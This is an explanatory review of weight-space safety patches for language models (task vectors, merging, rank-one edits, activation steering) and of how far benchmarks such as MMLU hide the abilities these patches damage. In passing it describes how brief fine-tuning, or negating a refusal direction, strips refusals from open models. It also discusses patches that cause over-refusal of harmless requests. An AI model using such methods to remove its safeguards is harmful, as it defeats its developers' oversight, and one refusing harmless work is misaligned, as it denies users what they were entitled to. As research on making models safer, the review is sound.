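# Which abilities language models lose when safety patches are applied to their weights

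## What a weight-space safety patch is

A weight-space safety patch is a change to a trained language model's parameters that is meant to make the model behave more safely without full retraining. An engineer may add a vector to the parameters, merge two models, or alter a few matrices. The patch can also have side effects, which are disturbances to abilities the engineer meant to leave alone. Researchers disagree about how large side effects usually are, partly because papers on patches tend to report a safety score and only one or two tests of knowledge or mathematics.

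A language model breaks text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers, where most of the computation is matrix multiplication. A module inside a layer typically takes a list of numbers h and computes Wh + b, where W is a matrix and b is a list of constants called the bias. W and b are weights, or parameters. Training sets them, and afterwards they stay the same for every prompt. The numbers in h and Wh + b are activations, which exist only while the model processes a text and differ between texts. Modules add their outputs to a running sum, the residual stream, which carries information from layer to layer. The letter θ stands for all of a model's weights.

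### Why a fine-tuned model may need a patch

Developers train a base model on a large body of text, then train it further on instructions and human preferences. The result is an instruct model, which follows requests but refuses harmful ones. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can fine-tune the instruct model, which means continuing its training on a smaller set of examples, for example from medicine or programming. Fine-tuning makes those examples more probable, but nothing in that objective preserves the refusals.

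A model can lose its safety behavior after very little fine-tuning. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned every weight of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 everyday instructions, none of them harmful. The attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get an answer a judge marks as unsafe, rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. With LoRA, a method that uses less compute and trains only a small correction to each matrix, the rate was 2.4% after the same 100 examples and 44.8% after 5,000.

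Publicly shared models show a milder and more uneven loss of safety. In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) audited fine-tuned models from the Hugging Face repository. Eight relatives of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct scored on average 4.9 points lower than the instruct model on a 100-point safety scale. One of the eight was the base model, which had never gone through the instruct stage. Four derivatives of Qwen3-1.7B showed no loss of safety on average.

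Fine-tuning seems to disconnect refusal more than erase it. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, ten safety examples brought attack success back to 0% after the 100-example run, which would be surprising if the model had to learn from scratch which requests are harmful. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured changes in the weights directly in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*. They trained one copy of a model on harmful answers and another on safe preferences, and used the resulting weight changes as a "danger" direction and a "safety" direction. They then tracked Qwen3-8B as it learned from 5,000 harmless examples. Its weights drifted steadily along the danger direction and hardly moved along the safety direction. Most of the drift came early, while the safety score slipped only from about 5 to 4. The score collapsed to below 1 later, when the drift had slowed. If this holds more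 widely, adding a safety direction afterwards moves the weights somewhere new instead of reversing the change that did the damage, which is one reason to check what else has changed in the model.

Han and Takahashi describe an organisation that downloads somebody else's fine-tuned model and must decide whether to release it, block it or patch it. The organisation may lack the computing budget, the time before release or the original training recipe needed to repeat the safety training. A patch prepared once from the instruct model can be used on many models fine-tuned from it, and Han and Takahashi's extraction step took one or two minutes on a single older graphics card for models of one to two billion parameters. The ten-example repair is a fair objection, since a short training run can also need little computing, but somebody must run and check that training for every model separately.

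### Adding and subtracting task vectors

A task vector is the difference between a fine-tuned model's weights and those of the model it started from:

τ = θ_tuned − θ_start

Task arithmetic treats this difference as a portable object. To give a model with weights θ the behaviour that τ carries, an engineer computes

θ_new = θ + λτ

where λ, the strength, sets how much of the vector to add. To remove a behaviour, the engineer fine-tunes a copy that shows it strongly and subtracts the result, θ_new = θ − λτ. A safety vector is a task vector meant to carry safe behaviour, for example the instruct model's weights minus those of a copy whose safety someone has deliberately trained away. The sums make sense only between models with the same architecture and a common ancestor, because a given position in the list of weights must do roughly the same job in both.

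The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) traces the framework to *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco et al., 2023). In the experiment closest to a safety patch, Ilharco's team fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic comments and subtracted the task vector from the original model. Toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%. Perplexity on Wikipedia text, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token, rose from 16.4 to 16.9. The increase looked small, but it was measured on one control, and an average over encyclopaedia text can hide larger losses in specific abilities.

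The recipe has worked less well on a larger model. *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (2025) reports that plain toxicity vectors could not detoxify Llama-2-7B without hurting its performance on reasoning and general knowledge. The paper's explanation is that a toxicity vector shares a component with vectors from unrelated fine-tuning, such as training on physics books or Roman novels, so subtracting the whole vector also removes something general. The paper proposes a method that filters out the shared component first, and the plain version's failure helps make the case for that method. The explanation is still plausible, because a model trained on toxic comments also learns how comments in general are written.

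### Merging two models

Model merging combines the weights of two or more models into one. The simplest form is linear interpolation:

θ_merged = (1 − λ)θ_A + λθ_B

Suppose A is a fine-tuned medical model, B is a safe instruct model, and both descend from the same weights θ₀ with task vectors τ_A and τ_B. The formula then becomes

θ_merged = θ₀ + (1 − λ)τ_A + λτ_B

which shows how merging differs from adding a safety vector. At λ = 0.3 the merged model keeps only 70% of the weight change that made A a medical model, whereas addition would leave τ_A whole and put something on top of it. Behaviour does not follow weights in proportion, so the medical skill may shrink by much less than 30%, or by more.

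Engineers also use more selective rules. SLERP moves from one model to the other along an arc, because a straight line between two weight vectors passes through shorter vectors. TIES keeps only the largest entries of each task vector, chooses a sign for each weight by a vote across the task vectors, and averages the entries with that sign. DARE deletes a random fraction p of a task vector's entries and multiplies the rest by 1/(1 − p), which keeps the expected total the same.

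It may seem odd that an average of two networks works at all. Song and Zheng give a bound that helps to explain it. Write ℓ for the loss (the error that training reduces) and K for a limit on how sharply ℓ curves. For the midpoint of two models,

ℓ(θ_mid) ≤ ½(ℓ(θ_A) + ℓ(θ_B)) + (K/8)‖θ_A − θ_B‖²

Models with a common starting point tend to lie close together, so the last term stays small. The bound covers only a single loss on the data used to compute it, so a merged model can satisfy the bound and still have lost an ability that those data barely test.

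The strength of the change, λ, matters in both methods. If B is a fine-tuned version of A, then λ = 0 gives A, λ = 1 gives B, and values in between interpolate. Values above 1 extrapolate past B to weights that no training run has reached. Song and Zheng note that extrapolation sometimes improves performance further, but the argument based on a shared low-loss region applies only to weights between the two models. With a borrowed safety vector, even λ = 1 gives a model that nobody has trained or tested.

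### Rank-one edits, with a small example

Task vectors and merges usually touch nearly every weight. A rank-one edit changes a matrix by the product of one column vector and one row vector, which is the simplest change a matrix can undergo. Han and Takahashi use

ΔW = λ v(vᵀW)

Here v is a direction of length 1 in the space of activations that W produces. The main versions of the edit compute v by running the instruct model on harmful and harmless prompts, recording the activations at the last token of each instruction, and subtracting one set's average from the other's. The layer-by-layer form of the edit sets λ to 0.2 for the smallest models tested and to 0.4 for models of 8 and 27 billion parameters. These values can't be compared with the λ of task arithmetic, which scales a different object.

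Take a matrix with two rows and two columns. Let W have rows (2, 1) and (0, 3), let v = (1, 0), and let λ = 0.2. Then vᵀW picks out the top row, (2, 1). Multiplying by v and by 0.2 gives an edit with rows (0.4, 0.2) and (0, 0), so the new matrix has rows (2.4, 1.2) and (0, 3). An input h = (1, 1) used to produce (3, 3) and now produces (3.6, 3). In general,

(W + ΔW)h = Wh + λ(vᵀWh)v

so the part of the output that lies along v grows by a fifth, whatever the input. The formula contains no test for harm. A question about baking that happens to produce some activation along v gets the same proportional boost as a question about explosives. The matrix leaves an input untouched only when vᵀWh = 0, that is, when the original output had nothing along v to amplify. The input (1, −2) is such a case, since it produces (0, −6) both before and after. In a real model the engineer edits dozens of matrices,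 and an input escapes completely only if it gives zero at every one of them.

The edit's effect depends on both the sign and the size of λ. At λ = −1, it deletes the component along v, and attackers use this to remove refusal from open models.

Other rank-one edits can act on different inputs. In *Steer2Edit*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) write the general form as ΔW = λukᵀ, which shifts the output for an input h by λu(kᵀh). The vector u sets the direction of the shift, and its size for each input depends on the inner product of k with h. If every harmless input in the example lay along (1, 1), an edit with k = (1, −1) would leave their outputs unchanged, but real activations do not separate so neatly. Sun and colleagues derive k proportional to Wᵀv, the same choice implicit in Han and Takahashi's formula, by requiring the edit to act most on the inputs where the matrix already writes most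 strongly along v. They limit the damage by scoring each attention head and neuron for its average alignment with v and leaving those with weak scores unedited.

### Activation steering, and when it is the same thing

Activation steering leaves the weights alone and adds a vector to the activations while the model runs. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) divides the procedure into choosing a concept, computing a vector for it, and adding that vector at chosen layers during generation. The vector often comes from a difference between contrasting prompts, such as truthful and deceptive ones. In symbols, the module's output becomes

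Wh + b + λv

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, point out that this is a change of bias, from b to b + λv. A constant added to a module's output at every token is therefore already a weight edit in disguise, and an engineer can store it in the model file (some architectures have no bias at that spot, in which case the engineer must add one). It is still a different edit from the rank-one kind, as the running example shows when the steering term is 0.6v:

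| Input h | Original output | After the rank-one edit | After adding 0.6v |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (3, 3) | (3.6, 3) | (3.6, 3) |
| (1, 0) | (2, 0) | (2.4, 0) | (2.6, 0) |
| (1, −2) | (0, −6) | (0, −6) | (0.6, −6) |
| (−1, 0) | (−2, 0) | (−2.4, 0) | (−1.4, 0) |

Steering and the rank-one edit have the same effect only on the first input. Steering moves every input by the same amount, including the one the rank-one edit doesn't change, and in the last row the two move the input in opposite directions.

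Steering can also rescale the part of an activation that lies along v. This operation, a projection onto v followed by scaling, turns an output x into (I + λvvᵀ)x, where I is the matrix that changes nothing. If x = Wh, the result equals (W + λvvᵀW)h, which is exactly the rank-one edit above. Zhu and Khalili (2026), in *WAQS*, use the general rule. Any steering of the form Mx + c, with M a fixed matrix and c a fixed vector, folds into the module before it:

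M(Wh + b) + c = (MW)h + (Mb + c)

Such steering may depend on the input and still fold, provided that the dependence has this "affine" form.

Conditional steering cannot be written as a fixed change to the weights. A rule that adds the vector v only when a detector flags the prompt as harmful makes the output jump at a threshold, and no fixed matrix and bias can reproduce a jump. Nor can they reproduce a rule that steers only the tokens the model writes and not those in the prompt, because a stored bias acts on all of them. Folding the vector into the weights therefore removes the condition that could have protected harmless requests from side effects.

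Steering can also differ from a weight edit because of where it is applied. In *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026) consider steering applied after a module has added its output F(x) to the residual stream x. Rescaling at that point changes the whole sum x + F(x), while an edit to the module's final matrix changes only F(x). In the small Llama model they measured, the outputs of one kind of module accounted for only 40 to 70% of the total magnitude across layers. They also show that small weight changes and small activation changes inside such a module have closely matching effects to first order, but the match worsens as the changes grow.

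Translation in the other direction, from a weight change to a steering vector, generally loses information because a weight change shifts each input differently. *First-Order Steering* (2026) derives vectors from LoRA corrections by fitting the constant shift that comes closest on average over a sample of activations. For the four inputs in the table, the rank-one edit shifts the first number by 0.6, 0.4, 0 and −0.4, so the best constant is 0.15, which is wrong for all four. Side effects measured under steering are therefore direct evidence about a weight edit only where the intervention folds exactly. In other cases they are evidence only by analogy, though the analogy is sometimes good.

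### What the usual tests measure

Much of this literature uses two benchmarks, MMLU and GSM8K, as proxies for general ability. MMLU mostly tests knowledge, using multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from law to physics. Each question has four options, so guessing earns about 25%. GSM8K contains several thousand school math word problems that take a few steps of arithmetic, and the grader usually checks only the final number.

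MMLU can detect serious damage. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, Llama's score fell from 68.6% to 55.0% after training on 100 examples and to 28.0%, barely above guessing, after 5,000. But those experiments fine-tuned all the weights, and a patch may harm abilities that multiple-choice questions don't test.

A safety score usually inverts the attack success rate, so a higher score means fewer successful attacks. Han and Takahashi compute it as 100 × (1 − attack success rate), averaged over several collections of harmful prompts. They judged answers by the majority verdict of three language models, which agreed unanimously on only 22.4% of about 276,000 judged items across all their tests. Using a single judge could change whether a patch appeared to improve or reduce safety, so a gain of two or three points is weak evidence. The score also doesn't measure how a model handles harmless requests,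 so a model that refused everything would get 100.

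## The case that safety patches cost little

Researchers who think safety patches do little damage to a model's other abilities point to how easily its refusals can be removed. If training on a hundred examples can remove them and leave the model as good at coding and exams as before, then whatever the training changed must be small and have little to do with coding or exams. An engineer who can isolate that change can reverse it, and the rest of the model should stay much as it was. When a patch does damage other abilities, these researchers blame its design, such as too large a vector or too many layers, and they expect a well-made patch to do almost no damage.

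The view that safety patches do little harm to a model's other abilities combines two claims, that the patches change the model only slightly and that they change parts its other skills don't rely on. The second claim matters more, because even a very small change can alter something that every skill depends on.

### Putting the refusals back with a vector

RESTA, short for "restoring safety through task arithmetic", set the pattern in 2024. In *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, Bhardwaj, Anh and Poria (2024) wanted a vector that represented only safety. They fine-tuned a copy of an aligned model, Llama-2-7B-Chat, on 100 harmful questions with compliant answers, then subtracted the copy's weights from the original's. They argue that this "unaligning" removes safety and leaves helpfulness unchanged, so the difference, δ, should represent mostly safety. Subtracting a base model from its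 aligned version would capture helpfulness too, because preference training teaches both together.

They then suppose that fine-tuning for a task adds a useful change τ and takes away some amount a of the safety vector:

θ_tuned = θ_safe + τ − aδ

Adding the vector back at strength λ gives

θ_tuned + λδ = θ_safe + τ − (a − λ)δ

At λ = a, the damage cancels and τ is unchanged. This result depends on the assumption that fine-tuning does its harm along δ. Wang and colleagues measured drift along a "danger" direction, which gives the assumption some support because δ is a direction of that kind with the sign reversed. But most of that drift came before safety collapsed, which the algebra doesn't explain.

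Bhardwaj and colleagues used λ = 0.5 on models fine-tuned for Chinese, Hindi, English, code and mathematics. On 550 harmful questions, the average share of unsafe answers fell from 33.6% to 13.2% for models tuned with LoRA and from 22.2% to 4.7% for fully tuned ones, compared with 2.2% for the original Llama-2. The paper reports that task performance fell by 2.41% for the LoRA models and 0.47% for the fully tuned ones. These are relative losses averaged over the five models, and the drops in percentage points were about 0.8 and 0.1. Most of the 2.41% loss comes from the code model, whose score on the HumanEval programming test fell from 15.9% to 14.6%, or two problems out of 164.

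So RESTA caused little loss of ability on these tests. But each model was evaluated on a single test that matched its fine-tuning data. The mathematics model, for example, was tested only on mathematics questions, so the results don't show whether it lost other abilities.

### Trimming the vector first

If the safety-relevant change is small, most of a task vector should be dispensable. In *Safety Arithmetic*, Hazra, Layek and colleagues (2024) first edited the weights. They fine-tuned a copy of the model on harmful answers, took the difference in weights as a harm vector, and subtracted only the 10% of its entries with the largest magnitude from the target model. Their second stage steers the model at run time by adding a vector, computed from about 30 questions paired with safe and harmful answers, at every layer and token, then rescaling each activation to its original length. Because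 the rescaling is not affine, this stage can't be folded into the weights.

The two stages together cut attack success on AdvBench, a collection of harmful instructions, from 19.8% to 6.2% for Llama-2-7B-Chat and from 61.0% to 24.2% for Mistral-7B-Instruct. The trimming result is good evidence for the view. With the weight edit alone, the trimmed vector lowered Llama-2's rate to 12.9%, while the whole vector raised it slightly, to 21.7%. Hazra and colleagues did not search over settings, so the whole vector might have worked better at a different strength.

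Several benchmark scores fell slightly, although the caption to their utility results reads "No degradation in performance is observed". MMLU fell from 46.9% to 45.6% for Llama-2 and from 62.0% to 60.1% for Mistral. MMLU has some 14,000 questions, so Llama-2's drop means about 180 fewer correct answers, which is small but probably real. The weight edit alone gave nearly the same MMLU score, so most of the loss comes from the edit rather than the steering. Llama-2 also lost about 1.5 points on HellaSwag (choosing the likeliest continuation of a passage) and on ARC (school science questions), and two mathematics models each lost about a point on GSM8K. Llama-2's score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, rose from 45.1% to 61.5%.

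Hazra and colleagues chose to keep 10% of the vector after seeing MMLU scores fall when they kept more. Because they tuned the patch to protect MMLU, they could not also use it as an independent check on the patch.

SafePatching adds a second patch to counter over-refusal (*Towards Comprehensive Post Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Safety Patching*, 2024). Zhao, Hu and colleagues made both patches from 500 harmful questions and answers. They trained one copy of the model to make the harmful answers less probable, which gave a safety patch, and another to make them more probable, which gave a patch that loosens refusals. They kept 30% of the entries in each patch, mostly at random, but gave priority to the few per cent that mattered most to one patch and not to the other. Then they rescaled both patches and added them.

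For Llama-2-7B-Chat, attack success on unseen prompts fell from 21.0% to 7.5%. The average over seven benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics went from 40.35 to 40.42. On MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations that GPT-4o graded from 1 to 10, the score rose from 6.01 to 6.14. Three other models showed similarly small changes. Mistral had the largest losses, 0.4 points on the average and 0.11 on MT-Bench.

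A method can barely lower the seven-test average and still do substantial damage on another test. In the same comparison, the competing method of gradient ascent, which trains the model directly against harmful answers, lowered the average by only 1.3 points, but MT-Bench fell from 6.01 to 4.01. Some of the paper's figures also need care, because several rows for competing methods on Llama-3-8B repeat the Llama-2 rows digit for digit, and SafePatching's refusal rate on one set of harmless requests is 3.3% in one table and 7.6% in another.

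### Merging with a model that is already safe

An engineer who has a safe instruct model to hand needs no harmful training data. MergeAlign, from Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues (2025), in *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs*, computes

θ_new = θ₀ + τ_domain + τ_aligned

where θ₀ is the base model, τ_domain leads to a specialist model and τ_aligned to the instruct model. Both vectors go in at full strength, so despite the name this is addition. With specialists built on Llama-3-8B, the share of safe answers on BeaverTails, a set of 3,021 test prompts, rose from 67.8% to 99.7% for medicine and from 79.7% to 99.7% for finance. The average over five medical tests went from 61.4 to 61.3, and over five financial tests from 74.5 to 74.1.

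Those averages look like the best possible case for cheap patches. The individual financial tests look different:

| Financial test | Specialist | Instruct model | Merged model | Change from specialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPB (sentiment of news sentences) | 65.6 | 71.0 | 74.3 | +8.8 |
| FiQA (sentiment of posts and headlines) | 81.7 | 79.1 | 83.2 | +1.5 |
| Headline (classifying headlines) | 87.1 | 84.3 | 87.1 | 0.0 |
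| ConvFinQA (calculations from company reports) | 74.4 | 61.9 | 67.6 | −6.8 |
| NER (finding names in text) | 63.6 | 57.9 | 58.2 | −5.4 |
| Average | 74.5 | 70.8 | 74.1 | −0.4 |

The score on a typical test moved up or down by 4.5 points, more than ten times the change in the average. The two large losses were on tests where the instruct model was much weaker than the specialist, which suggests that merging brought in some of the instruct model's weaknesses along with its safety. A bank that wanted the model for calculations would not be helped by its improvement at judging the sentiment of news.

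When Thakkar and colleagues merged Qwen-2.5's mathematics model with the instruct model, the mathematics model became worse at mathematics and less safe. The coding model kept its skill and became safer. They suggest that mathematical reasoning is unusually sensitive to changes in the weights. If so, the safety change has little effect on some skills but not on all of them.

Farn, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, use the simplest method, interpolating between a fine-tuned model and the instruct model it came from. They tried it on three model families and four tasks, with three training runs each. Attack success often fell close to the instruct model's level, while task performance held steady or improved. Because merging partly reverses all the changes made by fine-tuning, it can restore other abilities along with safety.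 Fine-tuning had lowered Llama-3-8B's score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows checkable instructions such as a word limit, and merging brought the score most of the way back. On the medical and tool-use tasks, though, Farn and colleagues measured performance by an answer's similarity to a reference text, and a wrong dose in an otherwise matching sentence might hardly lower that score.

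*SafeMERGE* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) limits the merge to layers that seem to need it. For each layer, it subtracts the base model's weights from the instruct model's to find the directions in which alignment training changed them. It then projects the layer's LoRA correction onto those directions and computes the cosine between the correction and its projection. A low cosine means that fine-tuning pushed the layer away from what alignment had changed, and SafeMERGE averages only these layers with layers from a copy trained on safety examples. Across four models and two tasks (GSM8K and PubMedQA, a test of questions about medical research), the patched models scored at most 0.4 points below the unpatched fine-tuned models, and in most cases they scored higher. For Llama-3.1-8B tuned on mathematics, harmful answers on one test fell from 28.3% to 8.8%.

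Djuhera and colleagues also retested the older methods, and the 2024 results held up less well. RESTA lowered scores on the target task by between 2.4 and 20.7 points. In the worst case, Qwen-2.5-7B fell from 77.0% to 56.3% on GSM8K. It had scored 54.6% before fine-tuning, so the patch erased nearly all of the gain from fine-tuning. Merging the models from before and after fine-tuning lowered the score by less than 1.5 points in six of the eight cases, but by 8.1 and 11.3 points in the other two. Djuhera and colleagues were testing rivals to their own method, and a better choice of strength might have reduced these losses.

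On the general benchmarks, MMLU fell by no more than 1.2 points and IFEval by no more than 1.1 in all eight RESTA cases. Djuhera and colleagues concluded that "all defenses preserve general reasoning", although the same table shows a loss of 20.7 points on word problems. The MMLU scores for Llama-2 could not have revealed damage anyway, because they were about 23%, slightly below guessing. Hazra and colleagues measured 46.9% for the same original model, so something was probably wrong with the test set-up.

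### Amplifying a single direction

Rank-One Safety Injection takes the idea of a small, separate change furthest. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *Turning the Spell Around*, compute a direction v from 50 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions and add to every matrix that writes to the residual stream

ΔW = λ v w̄ᵀ

where w̄ is the average of the rows of W. This is a rank-one edit like the one Han and Takahashi use, but with a different row vector. It shifts the output for an input h by λ(w̄ᵀh)v, and w̄ᵀh is simply the average of the numbers in Wh.

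In the earlier two-by-two example, W has rows (2, 1) and (0, 3), so w̄ = (1, 2). With v = (1, 0) and λ = 0.2, the output for the input (1, 1) changes from (3, 3) to (3.6, 3), the same result as before. The output for (1, −2), which Han and Takahashi's edit did not change, now moves from (0, −6) to (−0.6, −6), away from the safety direction. Abu Shairah and colleagues describe the edit as a consistent push towards refusal for an average input, but for other inputs the push varies in size and can reverse.

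The patch raised the refusal rate for harmful requests to between 92.7% and 100% on nine aligned models. Resistance to attacks improved much more. On one collection of adversarial prompts, attack success against Qwen2.5-7B fell from 90.7% to 36.7%, while its MMLU score rose by 0.1 points. No aligned model lost more than 0.6 points on MMLU. Four models whose makers had trained away their refusals also became safer, with almost no change on the benchmarks. Abu Shairah and colleagues first had to prompt these models to refuse, because the models otherwise refused too rarely for a refusal direction to be extracted.

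They infer from steady scores that the safety direction is "largely orthogonal" to what knowledge and reasoning require, but they did not measure the angles between it and directions that serve other skills. The scores were also steadier on some tests than on others. Four of the nine aligned models lost more than two points on BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage. The smallest, Qwen2.5-0.5B, lost 4.4 points on BoolQ, while its MMLU score changed by half a point. Its compliance with 512 ordinary, harmless instructions fell from 98.6% to 91.4%.

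### What the seven evaluations covered

The table sets out how far "no significant degradation" reaches. It covers the main evaluation in each paper and leaves safety tests aside.

| Patch | Abilities tested | Abilities not tested |
|---|---|---|
| RESTA (Bhardwaj and colleagues) | One test per model: commonsense choice in Chinese or English, inference in Hindi, code, or mathematics | Broad knowledge, instruction following, over-refusal, calibration, long-context retrieval |
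| Safety Arithmetic, a weight edit plus steering (Hazra and colleagues) | MMLU, HellaSwag, ARC, TruthfulQA, the specialist models' own tasks, over-refusal | Instruction following, calibration, long-context retrieval, other languages |
| SafePatching (Zhao and colleagues) | MMLU, four reasoning tests, two mathematics tests, MT-Bench, over-refusal | Code as a separate test, calibration, long-context retrieval, other languages |
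| MergeAlign (Thakkar and colleagues) | Five medical or five financial tests; code or mathematics for other specialists | Broad knowledge, instruction following, over-refusal, calibration, long-context retrieval, other languages |
| Pre- and post-tuning merging (Farn and colleagues) | Reasoning, medical dialogue, code, tool use; IFEval for one model | Broad knowledge, over-refusal, calibration, long-context retrieval, other languages |
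| SafeMERGE (Djuhera and colleagues) | GSM8K or PubMedQA, MMLU, IFEval | Code, over-refusal, calibration, long-context retrieval, other languages |
| Rank-One Safety Injection (Abu Shairah and colleagues) | MMLU, HellaSwag, ARC, BoolQ, TruthfulQA, compliance with ordinary requests | Mathematics, code, instruction following, calibration, long-context retrieval, other languages |

None of the seven evaluations tested calibration or long-context ability. Only RESTA's tested an ability outside English, and four didn't test whether the patched model still answered harmless requests. RESTA's was one of those four, and Zhao and colleagues later found that RESTA made Llama-2 refuse far more harmless requests. The models were also small by current standards. Most had 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the largest had 24 billion.

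### Comparing a patch with its alternatives

Defenders of patches also argue that a patch can be worth applying even if it noticeably weakens the model's abilities. An organisation cannot responsibly release an unsafe fine-tuned model as it is. Without a patch, it would have to train the model further, add a monitor, or withhold the model, and each of those has drawbacks. On this view, a patch is worth applying if its drawbacks are smaller than those of the other ways to reach the same level of safety.

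MergeAlign scored higher than direct safety training on both medical ability and safety. Thakkar and colleagues compared it with training the medical model using ORPO, a method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The merged model scored 61.3 on the medical tests and gave 99.7% safe answers. The ORPO models scored 59.8 and 81.5% when trained with LoRA, and 58.6 and 89.6% when all the weights were trained. The comparison was somewhat uneven because the ORPO runs used a public dataset, while the merge reused, as merges are meant to, all the safety training that Meta had put into its instruct model.

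A more dramatic figure comes from Guo, Xu and Ritter (2026), in *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions*. Their subject is TrajSafe, a separate small model that watches a conversation and inserts guidance for the main model. As a reference point they tested Qwen3-4B-SafeRL, a version of Qwen3-4B whose developers had trained it further for safety by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs. The baseline is the ordinary Qwen3-4B:

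| Test | Qwen3-4B | With TrajSafe | Qwen3-4B-SafeRL | Loss from safety training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 72.1% | 71.9% | 63.1% | 9.0 points (12% of the original score) |
| MultiChallenge average | 46.5% | 45.4% | 35.9% | 10.6 points (23% of the original score) |

The paper's text gives the MMLU loss as "9%", but the unit is percentage points. MultiChallenge tests whether a model keeps track of instructions and facts over several turns. It has only 273 conversations, so the gap is about 29 of them.

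These numbers show that safety training can substantially reduce a model's abilities. They don't show that a patch would have done less damage, because Guo, Xu and Ritter tested no weight-space patch. They also tested only one model, and their main safety comparison leaves out SafeRL, so the loss can't be weighed against a safety gain on the same conversations. Djuhera and colleagues compared SafeMERGE with mixing safety examples into the fine-tuning data. SafeMERGE scored higher on the target task in all eight cases, but by only 0.2 to 1.1 points. Alternatives to a patch may also have small drawbacks. TrajSafe lowered the MMLU score by 0.2 points and made each turn take about a third longer.

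### What a small average loss implies

A small loss on MMLU and a few similar tests shows that a patch has not badly damaged the model. Heavy damage to the weights would lower the MMLU score by more than a point, as it did when Guo, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on everyday instructions. SafeMERGE and Rank-One Safety Injection also show that a large safety gain need not bring a large loss of general knowledge.

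The evidence doesn't show that safety is separate from all of a model's other skills, because it covers only a handful of them, which researchers chose mostly because everybody else reports them. The RESTA retest is close to a direct counterexample to reasoning from MMLU alone, since mathematical skill fell by 20.7 points while MMLU fell by 0.8. RESTA is an old method, and SafeMERGE avoided this loss, but MMLU differed by only about a point between the two, so it would have been little help in identifying which one had harmed mathematical skill.

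A patched model can also keep nearly the same score while giving different answers. Llama-3.1-8B went from 68.0% to 67.6% on MMLU after Rank-One Safety Injection, a net loss of about 56 questions out of 14,000. The patch might have made 56 right answers wrong and changed nothing else, or made 1,056 right answers wrong and corrected 1,000 others. Accuracy would be the same either way, so readers can't tell from the published totals which happened.

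## The case that standard benchmarks miss the damage

A patched model can keep most of its MMLU score but lose the ability to write a correct answer more than a few words long. Researchers who distrust the usual evaluations need to show only that this sometimes happens and that MMLU scores are a poor indicator of it.

### What a multiple-choice score leaves out

The usual test software for MMLU compares the probabilities that the model gives to the letters A, B, C and D as the next token, and takes the most likely letter as the answer. It ignores every other token. Suppose an instruct model gives the four letters 60%, 20%, 10% and 10%, and A is correct. A patch then moves 99% of the probability to "I", the start of "I'm sorry", which leaves the letters with 0.6%, 0.2%, 0.1% and 0.1%. The model would now refuse the question if it had to write an answer, but its MMLU score would not change.

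A patched model also has more chances to make a mistake in a long answer than in a one-letter answer. A worked solution to a GSM8K problem takes perhaps 150 tokens, and one wrong digit can ruin it. If a patch adds an independent probability p of a fatal mistake at each token, a solution that would have been right stays right with probability (1 − p)¹⁵⁰. This probability is 86% for p = 0.1%, 22% for p = 1%, and 1% for p = 3%. Real mistakes aren't independent, and models sometimes correct themselves, so the formula shows only that a small increase in errors per token can have a large effect.

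Guessing also limits how far a multiple-choice score can fall. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) tests the effect of adding a task vector to the base version of Google's Gemma-3-12B at more than full strength. As the strength, λ, rose from 1.1 to 1.8, the score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, fell from 32.6% to 27.9%. That is more than half the distance to the 25% expected from guessing. Scores on the study's two tests of written answers, competition mathematics and instruction following, fell much further, from 75.4% to 32.5% and from 55.1% to 2.4%. Multiple-choice tests can also show large drops, though. The score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options, fell from 38.4% to 17.8%.

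### Five ways to suppress a trait

Perin, Boscaini and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest comparison of the two kinds of test in *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control*. They edited Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct to amplify or suppress three traits, which they call evil, hallucination (making things up) and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Suppressing a trait is closest to a safety patch. For each trait, they generated answers under system prompts that encouraged or discouraged it, then used a language model to filter out answers that were incoherent or didn't fit the prompt. All five methods they compared start from these answers.

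Two of the methods involve fine-tuning. One is the ordinary task vector, for which Perin and colleagues used answers showing the trait. Contrastive weight steering, which Constanza Fierro and Fabien Roger introduced in 2025, fine-tunes one copy on answers with the trait (θ₊) and another on answers without it (θ₋):

θ_new = θ + λ(θ₊ − θ₋)

Changes common to both copies, such as a drift towards a certain style of answer, cancel out, so the vector should represent the trait more purely. A negative λ suppresses the trait. Perin and colleagues trained these copies for at most 100 steps at a low learning rate, so the differences were small and λ had to be large (4 to 6 for Llama and 10 to 18 for Qwen).

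The other three methods need no fine-tuning. They all use a direction v, the average activation over answers with the trait minus the average over answers without it. Activation steering adds λv at a single middle layer. Steer2Edit uses the rank-one edits of Sun and colleagues, who set a separate strength for each attention head or neuron. If g is the cosine between v and the component's average output, the strength is

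λ = sign(g) × max(|g| − ρs, 0) / (ρ(1 − s))

where ρ restrains the edit as a whole and s controls how many components it skips. One setting that Perin and colleagues selected for Llama's attention heads was ρ = 0.1 and s = 0.3. A head with g = 0.2 then gets λ ≈ 2.4, while a head with g = 0.02 gets no edit. At ρ = 0.7, neither would get one.

Training-free task vectors are Perin and colleagues' own method. They are also rank-one edits, of the form

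ΔW = λvqᵀ

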